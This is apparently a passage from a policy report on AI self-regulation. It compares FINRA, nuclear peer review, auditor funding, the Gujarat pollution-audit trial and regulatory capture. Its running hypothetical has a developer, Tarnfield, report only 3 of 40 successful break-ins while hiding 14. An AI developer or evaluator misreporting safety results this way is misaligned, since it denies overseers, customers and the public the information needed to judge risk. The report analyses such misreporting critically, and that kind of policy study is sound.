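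SAFA, as reported, would have no such agency overseeing it, so the comparison with FINRA is generous. The companies would be copying FINRA's industry-funded structure without its accountability to the public.

Even with the SEC behind it, FINRA has a mixed record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some larger brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" to warn investors. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms on securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that others can check.

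These failings don't prove that a government agency would have done better. The SEC itself received detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff for years before his fraud collapsed in 2008. Nobody has run a fair test, which would compare FINRA with direct regulation of the same firms.

The courts have also limited what a private regulator can do alone. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that tried to keep a model off the market without government review would probably face the same objection. Any self-regulatory organisation with real power may therefore legally need government supervision.

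### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a more encouraging example of an industry policing itself, though it works mostly in secret. American nuclear companies created it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other plants. They visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work and grade the plant's performance. The company's chief executive gets the results, and the heads of the other companies learn the grades. A poor grade is embarrassing in front of peers and can raise the plant's insurance costs.

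The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore had a strong reason to care about the others' safety. AI companies are in a partly similar position, since a disaster caused by one model could bring harsh rules for everyone. But most nuclear utilities sold electricity in separate areas and lost nothing by teaching one another, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and might gain business from a rival's embarrassing incident.

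INPO also works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator that licenses plants and can close them. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO had criticised the management for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987, the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism carried far more weight after the shutdown. It pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

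American reactors became much more reliable after 1979, going from less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience. Peer review can miss problems. INPO and the commission both failed to catch damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

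INPO is a very poor model for disclosure. It does not publish its plant evaluations, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold safety reports that INPO had supplied voluntarily. Operators may well speak more frankly because of this confidentiality. If SAFA worked like INPO, Tarnfield's rivals would hear about its 14 successful break-ins and might shame it into better safeguards, but the bank that wanted to buy the model would still see only the figure of 3 out of 40.

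### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in June for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the proposed agency could block model releases from its first day, whereas Hassabis's body would start with voluntary reviews. Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

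Under Amodei's plan, officials would write the standard and Tarnfield would have no vote. If Tarnfield refused to hand over its test logs, the agency could block the model's release. Anthropic's work on SAFA doesn't necessarily contradict the plan, because a company can want a law and still join a voluntary scheme while Congress fails to pass one. But SAFA could also weaken the case for a law by giving legislators a reason to believe the problem was already being handled.

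An agency can also hand much of the work back to the companies. The FAA let Boeing's own employees carry out a large part of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had full legal power over Boeing but relied on the company partly because Boeing had more engineers who understood the aircraft. An AI agency with strong powers and few specialists might accept Tarnfield's draft for the same reason.

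American officials have had trouble filling the top job at even a small agency. Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding people with industry ties protects an agency's independence, but much of the expertise is in the industry. A statutory agency would need to offer good pay and some protection from sudden changes at the White House.

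### Five unsettled questions

In July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi had advised the government's standards institute on AI. The three thought a FINRA-style body under the SEC could be reasonable, but that five questions about its design would decide whether it worked.

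FINRA's public board members outnumber those from the industry, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. On the imaginary board of 13, this could happen if one independent member started to hope for a job at Tarnfield, even though the board would still have an independent majority on paper.

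A body with early access to every leading AI model would face a national security problem that FINRA has never faced. It would be an obvious target for spies, who would value a test that shows how a model could attack a power grid. If the security agencies took control, the body could end up serving them and publishing very little. If it avoided secret work altogether, it might miss the most dangerous abilities. Either way, someone must decide which findings to publish, and companies should not be able to withhold embarrassing results by calling them national secrets.

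The body would also need legitimacy. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo may not want an American organisation funded by American companies to set international standards. Americans might not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Adding these subjects would win more support, but a body that tried to measure everything might do the urgent tests badly.

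Nguyen and colleagues treat access and talent as one question. An independent board can evaluate only what companies let its staff see, and companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's terms for its four assessors show how much such access can leave out. People who can test a frontier model properly are also scarce, and most of them work for the companies.

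Nobody has a settled way to measure the risks of frontier AI. Models become too capable for existing tests, reports often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that has changed since it was tested. A standard tied to today's best test could be useless within a year, even if a fully independent board wrote it.

Nguyen and colleagues don't think these problems justify delay. They recommend separating three jobs from the start: writing the safety specifications, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. Companies could pay for the tools but should have no influence over the specifications, which would need other funding. Under this arrangement, Tarnfield's engineers could help build a better test network without deciding which of its results Tarnfield had to report.

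### Expertise, speed and the power to punish

Supporters of self-regulation argue that government lacks the necessary experts. Hassabis wants industry funding because the body would need world-class specialists and substantial computing power, and Google's plan includes competitive salaries. This is a strong argument for paying staff well, and CAISI's troubles support it, but it doesn't show that companies need votes. A public agency with a special pay scale could hire the same people, and companies could explain their tests without voting on the rules.

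Speed is the other main argument for a private body. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter, and federal rulemaking is much slower than that. But FINRA isn't especially quick either, since the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested rule while the public objects and officials consider the objections. A private body could save that time only by giving up the review that makes FINRA accountable. One compromise would be to put lasting duties, such as the duty to report the best result, in rules that an agency approves, and let technical staff change the test questions as needed.

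Critics doubt that a voluntary standard would change much. Tom Wheeler, a Brookings fellow and former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the international bodies that set banking and anti-money-laundering standards worked because there were real penalties for ignoring them. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said in remarks quoted by TechCentral. He also warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to act.

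The first objection is a little too strong, since California could fine a large developer that promised in its SB 53 framework to follow SAFA's standard and then didn't. Wheeler's second point is harder to answer. The White House asked the companies to agree among themselves first, and officials can now point to SAFA when asked what they are doing about standards.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted that it might be practical to start with voluntary tests, but he wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis gave no date for making the tests compulsory and didn't say who would judge whether they worked. If the board made that judgment, the companies could keep the scheme voluntary for years by pointing out faults in the tests, and many of those faults would be real.

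A private standard should also not protect a company from existing law. Lina Khan said in 2023, when she chaired the FTC, that there was no AI exemption to the laws on the books. That applies to these proposals too, although she said it well before they were made. If Tarnfield completed SAFA's form correctly and still misled its customers, the FTC could bring a case for deception. Jay Clayton, who leads the government's AI task force, has said that it would rely on the FTC or the Justice Department to deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Enforcement would only help after the misleading report was out, and the FTC would need to know about the other 14 successes.

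### Auditors before standards

The White House accord of 29 September gives companies another forum for writing standards. Its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. This commitment to meet may matter more than the accord's other promises, because rivals who agree to slow down or limit their products can break antitrust law. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of doing so. The accord might give companies some legal protection when they discuss safety, but it isn't a law, and a court may not treat it as permission. A self-regulatory organisation created by statute would have a clearer defence, since Congress could specify what its members could agree on.

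On 3 December, the task force met the signatories and announced dates for audits and internal standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have to finish the standards.

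## Who pays for the standard and the checks

The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors. A company normally chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to use it again. Standard-setters and the organizations that carry out checks can also be funded in other ways, and these differ in who can cut off the money after an unwelcome finding.

### Five sources of money

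| Source | How it works | Who can withdraw the money | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Tarnfield hires an evaluator to check its model | Tarnfield | When the contract ends, or sooner if the contract allows |
| Membership dues | Companies pay an association that writes standards | Any member willing to leave | Usually within a year |
| Pooled levy | Every company pays into one fund, which pays the checkers | The legislature, if the levy is compulsory; any contributor, if it is voluntary | Years for a law; a year or less for a voluntary fund |
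| Philanthropy | A foundation or rich individual makes a grant | The donor | When the grant ends, often after one to three years |
| Public money | A government runs or funds the checker | Ministers or legislators | Usually at the next budget |

Dues give companies less power over the body that collects them when membership is compulsory. A brokerage has to keep paying FINRA's fees to sell securities to the public, whereas a developer can leave the Frontier Model Forum and still sell AI.

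When the money arrives matters because an evaluator that already has two years' funding can publish a damaging report and then look for new funders. An evaluator that needs Tarnfield's next payment to cover salaries may soften the wording of its report after only a polite hint from Tarnfield.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an evaluator discovers Tarnfield's 14 successful break-ins and considers leaving them out of its report. Honesty pays if

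chance of being caught × loss if caught > future fees that honesty would cost.

Tarnfield's contract earns the evaluator $2 million in profit a year and could last another five years, so it is worth $10 million. An honest report would reduce the chance of keeping it by 60 percentage points, an expected loss of $6 million. If anyone caught the evaluator hiding the result, it would lose $20 million of other business, but the chance of that is only 5%, so the expected loss is $1 million. The evaluator therefore does better by hiding the result.

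If all developers instead pay into a fund that assigns evaluators by lot, Tarnfield can still complain about an honest evaluator. The complaint might reduce the evaluator's chance of future work by 5 percentage points, which would cost the evaluator $0.5 million. That is less than the $1 million the evaluator would expect to lose by being dishonest, so honesty is now more profitable.

But evaluators can also save money by doing less work. Rerunning Tarnfield's test with better tools would cost $1 million, while copying the figure of 3 of 40 from the company's report would cost nothing. This saving belongs on the right-hand side of the condition, with the lost fees. The fund could repeat one in five evaluations at random, which would raise the chance of being caught to about 20%.

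| Who chooses the evaluator | Gain from a false report | Expected loss without repeat tests | Expected loss with repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnfield | $7 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| The fund | $1.5 million | $1 million | $4 million |

With these numbers, the evaluator does better by reporting honestly only if the fund both chooses the evaluator and repeats some of the tests. The result could differ with other numbers. For example, a well-known evaluator with many clients has more to lose and might report honestly even if Tarnfield were paying.

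Many evaluators would report the 14 successes whatever the consequences for them. But bias needn't be deliberate, and psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's affairs can't stay impartial even if they try. Even an evaluator that works for free can lose access to future models by reporting honestly. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need developers' cooperation to get this access, which may put pressure on them to avoid awkward findings.

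### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a certified private firm that the plant chose and paid. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, which was often less than an honest audit would have cost, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

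All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
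- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution limit. Many false readings were just under the limit, where they presumably looked plausible. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

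The plants also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut it most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so these plants stood to lose the most from an accurate report.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. Other evidence in the paper suggests that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. The researchers also supplied the pool's money, according to their longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), so the experiment didn't test a levy. An industry that had to fund the pool might have disputed the fee or tried to control who ran it.

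A pollution auditor also has a much easier job than an AI evaluator. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams that test the same model with different tools may get scores of 3 and 14 out of 40, even if both are honest. Random rechecks would work for AI only if the standard specified how hard an evaluator must try to draw out the model's abilities.

The regulator was convinced enough to issue guidelines in 2015 that required auditors to be assigned at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

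### Bonds and drugs

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors rely on the ratings, but the borrower usually pays for them and can take its next bond to another agency.

Moody's switched from charging investors to charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap in a 2012 study of bonds that both agencies had rated. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it alone charged borrowers. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose for bonds where it had most to gain from pleasing the borrower, such as those with larger expected fees.

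Duflo and colleagues cite two studies with similar findings about credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored the debt was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

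Charging readers instead is difficult because they can share what they buy. Investors could photocopy S&P's ratings and pass them on, which is one common explanation for the switch to charging borrowers. Similarly, if one bank paid for a test of Tarnfield's model, every other bank could use the result for free once it was public. Customers therefore tend to pay too little for public information, even if they all want it.

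In medicine, sponsors can influence results without anyone falsifying anything. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined studies that compared drug and device trials paid for by manufacturers with trials paid for by others. It covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

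Manufacturers' trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17–1.37). If 50 of every 100 other trials had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 manufacturers' trials would. Manufacturers' reports were also less likely than others to draw conclusions that matched their results, although only six papers had measured this. The review found no clear difference in results about harm, but that estimate was very imprecise.

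Some of the gap may be innocent, because a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak rival or a low dose, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks on trial quality did not explain the gap, so a checklist may also miss bias in AI tests. Checking the arithmetic behind Tarnfield's 3 of 40 would reveal no error, because the bias lies in which test the company chose to report.

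Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Shared funding may have reduced the bias, or companies may have paid the full cost only when they were confident of success.

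### How accounting standards get their money

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rules for American companies' accounts. It used to depend partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee that publicly traded companies pay in proportion to their market value. The SEC reviews the fee every year.

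Suppose the fee raises $40 million from companies worth $50 trillion altogether. If Tarnfield were a listed company worth $50 billion, it would owe $40,000. It couldn't legally withhold the fee over a new rule it disliked, and the board would hardly notice the loss if it withheld the money anyway.

The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the ISSB's sustainability standards and the accounting standards used in much of the world, can't impose a fee on anyone. It relies on contributions from governments, companies and accounting firms, and on income from publications and licences. Some countries collect their share through a levy on listed companies, but the foundation can't require others to. A large contributor that dislikes a standard can therefore give less the next year.

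Donors to a standard-setter may expect access in return. In early 2001, the foundation behind the international accounting standards was seeking money from Enron, which went bankrupt that December. A partner at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, wrote in an email that Enron's chief accounting officer was inclined to give but wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the people involved. The email doesn't show that a donation would have influenced any standard, but Enron could not have offered money in return for access if it had owed a compulsory fee instead.

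A secure income doesn't protect a standard-setter from politicians. In the 1990s, FASB wanted companies to count employee stock options as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Companies lobbied hard, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the plan in 1994, and the board backed down. It tried again after it had the levy. The House voted to block most of the change in July 2004, but the Senate didn't follow, and the board issued the rule that December. The levy may have helped, although Enron and other scandals had also made it much harder to defend accounting that made profits look better.

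The act still lets each company hire and pay its own auditor, although a second compulsory fee helps to fund a board that inspects auditors and can punish them. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not require it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could take away an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could make misconduct by auditors more likely to be caught, but auditors would still have a reason to please their clients.

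### Pooling money for AI checks

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund. Leading companies might each contribute 0.05% of what they spend on data centres and other capital for general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that came to $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to move to another company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

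This would remove Tarnfield's power to sack an evaluator that reported the 14 successes. But the fund would be voluntary. If Tarnfield were one of five equal contributors, it could threaten to leave and take a fifth of the administrator's budget with it. A law could fix this by making the contribution compulsory.

The plan also leaves out two parts of the Gujarat package: having the fund assign assessors at random, and having someone repeat a sample of their tests. It does include rotation, but Gujarat already had rotation when 29% of its audits were false.

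Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the scheme by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. They cite the fund's original management as a precedent, because an outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. The fund lost that independence when Meridian, which announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, was replaced by the Forum, the companies' own association.

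The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum's founding companies set up with philanthropists, is a $12 million programme of research grants and doesn't pay for audits. The Forum reports that 12 recipients shared $4 million in the first round and 11 shared more than $5.2 million in November 2025. The Forum had revenue of only about $3 million in its 2025 financial year. It depends on its members far more than they depend on it, because they could easily replace that money or do without the services it pays for.

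Partnership on AI, which drafted the disclosure recommendations based on company reporting, receives money from both companies and philanthropies. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft gave it multi-year grants at the start, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Every company that joins now makes an annual contribution. Partnership on AI has also listed the Ford, MacArthur, Knight and Sloan foundations among its funders.

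Under its rules, the main corporate gifts support the organisation as a whole, so a company can't pay for a particular project. Companies and non-profits have equal numbers of seats on the board, and directors don't decide what individual projects conclude. These are good protections against companies buying influence outright. But a company can still end its contribution after a report it dislikes, and staff presumably know which companies contribute.

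Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers as another source, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. An insurer would want to know about Tarnfield's 14 successes, but it cares only about losses it might have to cover. If Tarnfield's policy paid out at most $1 billion, the insurer would have little financial reason to distinguish between a $10 billion disaster and the $500 billion outbreak in the earlier example. They don't recommend any one model, because there is so little evidence on which works best.

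### What the evaluators accept

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from the staff of frontier developers. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder said it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

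METR accepts free use of developers' models. It could have afforded to pay for the $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI gave it for the Hugging Face investigation. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). But money can't replace access to a company's unreleased models, and the company can end that access much faster than a foundation can end a grant.

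AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage runs, studies how audits should work and helps write standards for them, but does not plan to sell audits. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. It takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits, and that no single donor provides most of the institute's money.

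Unlike METR, AVERI takes donations from developers' current and former employees, as long as they aren't executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors know the companies' secrets and want more accountability. That may well be true, but employees often own shares in their company, and an unfavorable audit could lower the value of those shares. METR's stricter rule is therefore easier for an outsider to trust.

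But refusing all payment means that charities subsidise some of the richest companies in the world. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that tests models, therefore charges developers the market rate where it can. In *We are committed to transparency*, it limits this income to 10% of its annual revenue and promises to disclose the share. With that limit, losing the income would hurt FAR.AI but wouldn't close it. It also keeps the right to publish findings that aren't confidential, and has turned down contracts that would restrict that right.

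Commercial firms have no such limit. Anthropic is bringing in evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and paying for the work directly. Anthropic wrote on its blog that funding should eventually come "from pooled or government sources", CNBC reports. One contract is unlikely to matter much to a firm of Accenture's size. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, under which the two have sought to sell Claude to businesses since December 2025, is a bigger concern. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron's accounts while earning millions from the company in consulting fees.

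### Donors and governments have interests too

Developers can fairly reply that philanthropists aren't neutral. Many donors to AI evaluators fear a catastrophe, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to renew its grants. That could bias its reports toward finding danger. METR did publish a largely reassuring conclusion about the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's own misconduct, but one report can't rule out a general bias.

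Some donors also have financial ties to developers. Besides Jaan Tallinn, the investors in Anthropic's first large funding round included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook. Much of the money for AI safety work comes from these three.

| Donor | Where the money comes from | What it has supported |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | METR, FAR.AI |
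| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | METR, FAR.AI, the AI Safety Fund |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | AVERI, FAR.AI |

FAR.AI names all three among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). There is no public evidence that any of these donors has tried to change an evaluation. But an evaluator with several donors is less independent than it looks if the donors share the same investments and concerns. It would help if evaluators disclosed their donors' stakes in AI companies as well as the donors' names.

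Two of AVERI's funders want more audits, so AVERI may be slow to conclude that audits don't work. The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes its own standards, sees audits as a way to check that customers meet them. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license private organisations to verify AI companies' safety. It helped draft language for the FRONTIER Act, which includes such a scheme, according to CNBC.

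Public funding depends on politics. Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute at £66 million, far more than most private evaluators have. But in February 2025 the government renamed the institute, which had been called the AI Safety Institute, and narrowed its focus to security, excluding work on bias. A government may also want to protect a leading domestic AI company, or keep a model's hacking ability secret so that its own spies can use it.

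These are real problems, but some sources of money are still worse than others. A worried philanthropist might encourage an evaluator to exaggerate a danger, but Tarnfield has the evidence and staff to argue back. If Tarnfield pays an evaluator to understate a danger, the public may have no way of finding out. Tarnfield can also cut off both the fee and access to the model, while a foundation can cut off only its grant.

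Licensing auditors would not by itself solve the problem. Gujarat's auditors needed a government certificate, and many still gave the regulator the results the factories wanted. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might start "rubber-stamping" companies' work to keep their business. Oversight would have to cover who chooses and pays the auditor.

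## Whether the firms' participation amounts to capture

AI companies help draft the standards for their own disclosures, and their money reaches many of the people who write those standards and check the reports. Critics call this capture. There is plenty of evidence that the companies have influence, but much less evidence of what it has changed.

### How an industry acquires its rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year. He thought that voters would reject the limit if they could cast an informed vote on it alone. But they can only choose representatives, who decide on every issue, so an industry with a lot at stake can often get its way.

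Stigler tested the theory on limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Railways were losing freight to trucks, so they had an interest in strict limits. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers used many of them, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks.

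This fits the theory, but a state that only wanted to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better surfaces. Texas and Louisiana provide stronger evidence. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway. The number of stations a truck serves does not affect how much weight a road can bear. A critic of a disclosure standard could look for similar evidence, such as an exemption that makes sense only as a favour to one company.

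Stigler's claim about regulation in general went well beyond such cases, as a fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, points out.

### Influence without bribes

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes a subtler process, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. Kwak argues that they are more likely to adopt the views of people who belong to their own group, have high status or move in the same social circles. Some experiments support this. For example, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own randomly chosen platoon more than members of other platoons.

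Kwak describes a visit to a large financial company in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the agency that already regulated the company.

An official who works on AI could easily feel the same way about a Tarnfield engineer who went to the same university and knows far more about the model. But the official may also agree with the engineer for good reasons, and Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. Kwak (2016) admits in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that it is hard to find data on things like whether regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

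### What would count as proof

To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss require evidence that a policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry intended this. A critic must also define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, and show that the industry acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

A revealing document may not be enough to prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that supervised the railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do.

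If a Tarnfield executive wrote an email praising a weak voluntary standard because it would keep legislators quiet, a critic alleging capture would still have to show that Tarnfield had made the standard weak.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or completely replace the rule. If companies talked a committee out of requiring their best test results, the rest of the disclosure form might still be worth having, though critics often go straight from alleging capture to demanding abolition.

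### The charge against AI disclosure standards

Applied to AI, the charge combines four claims:

1. The public needs certain facts about frontier models.
2. Disclosure standards have repeatedly moved away from requiring those facts.
3. The companies' efforts caused much of this movement.
4. The companies intended it.

People disagree about what the public needs. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and heard 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but some experts also mentioned fairness, innovation or competitiveness. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) wants standards to compare AI's risks with real-world outcomes without it, rather than with zero risk. On that view, a reporting rule that delayed a useful medical model could harm the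 public.

Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that critics could infer what the public interest is from the laws a legislature has passed. For example, a critic could fairly judge rules under SB 53 by the legislature's call for mandatory, standardised and objective reporting. A narrow claim, such as that a bank should know a model's best hacking result before buying the model, is also easier to defend than a broad one.

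The other three claims depend on what changed in particular standards and why.

### What experts thought in 2024

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some risks and away from others. It also includes offering a company's own measurements and voluntary policies as the starting point for regulation. This is probably the most important kind of influence on disclosure standards, because whoever defines the measurement largely decides what a report can reveal.

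Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and the selective release of information in nine. Only one expert talked about companies flooding officials with more material than they could read, and only one suggested that companies might be deliberately slowing standards bodies.

The study records the opinions of experts, some of whom the researchers found through people they knew. None of the experts was working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to exert influence before asking which ones mattered, which may have affected their answers. They also spoke before the EU code and SB 53 existed, so their view that companies had not captured policy does not show that either one is free of capture.

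### Who had access in Europe

Some of the experts described companies' attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act during negotiations. Companies had sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold, which would have left fewer models under the strictest rules. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some requirements. This is good evidence of action and intent, but the final Act still put safety duties on the most capable models, including open ones, so the lobbying at most partly succeeded.

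The code of practice caused a separate dispute in April 2025, when two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that separate workshops gave developers privileged access to the drafters. Most other participants were limited to written comments and large online meetings. The March draft had also moved some risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, from the list that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider.

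Developers therefore had better access, and one part of the text became less demanding. The complaint does not establish that the access caused the change, since the drafters may have decided independently that discrimination did not fit the Act's definition of a systemic risk. To find out, someone would need to compare each draft with the developers' requests and the drafters' reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Other parts of the code remained demanding enough that Meta refused to sign.

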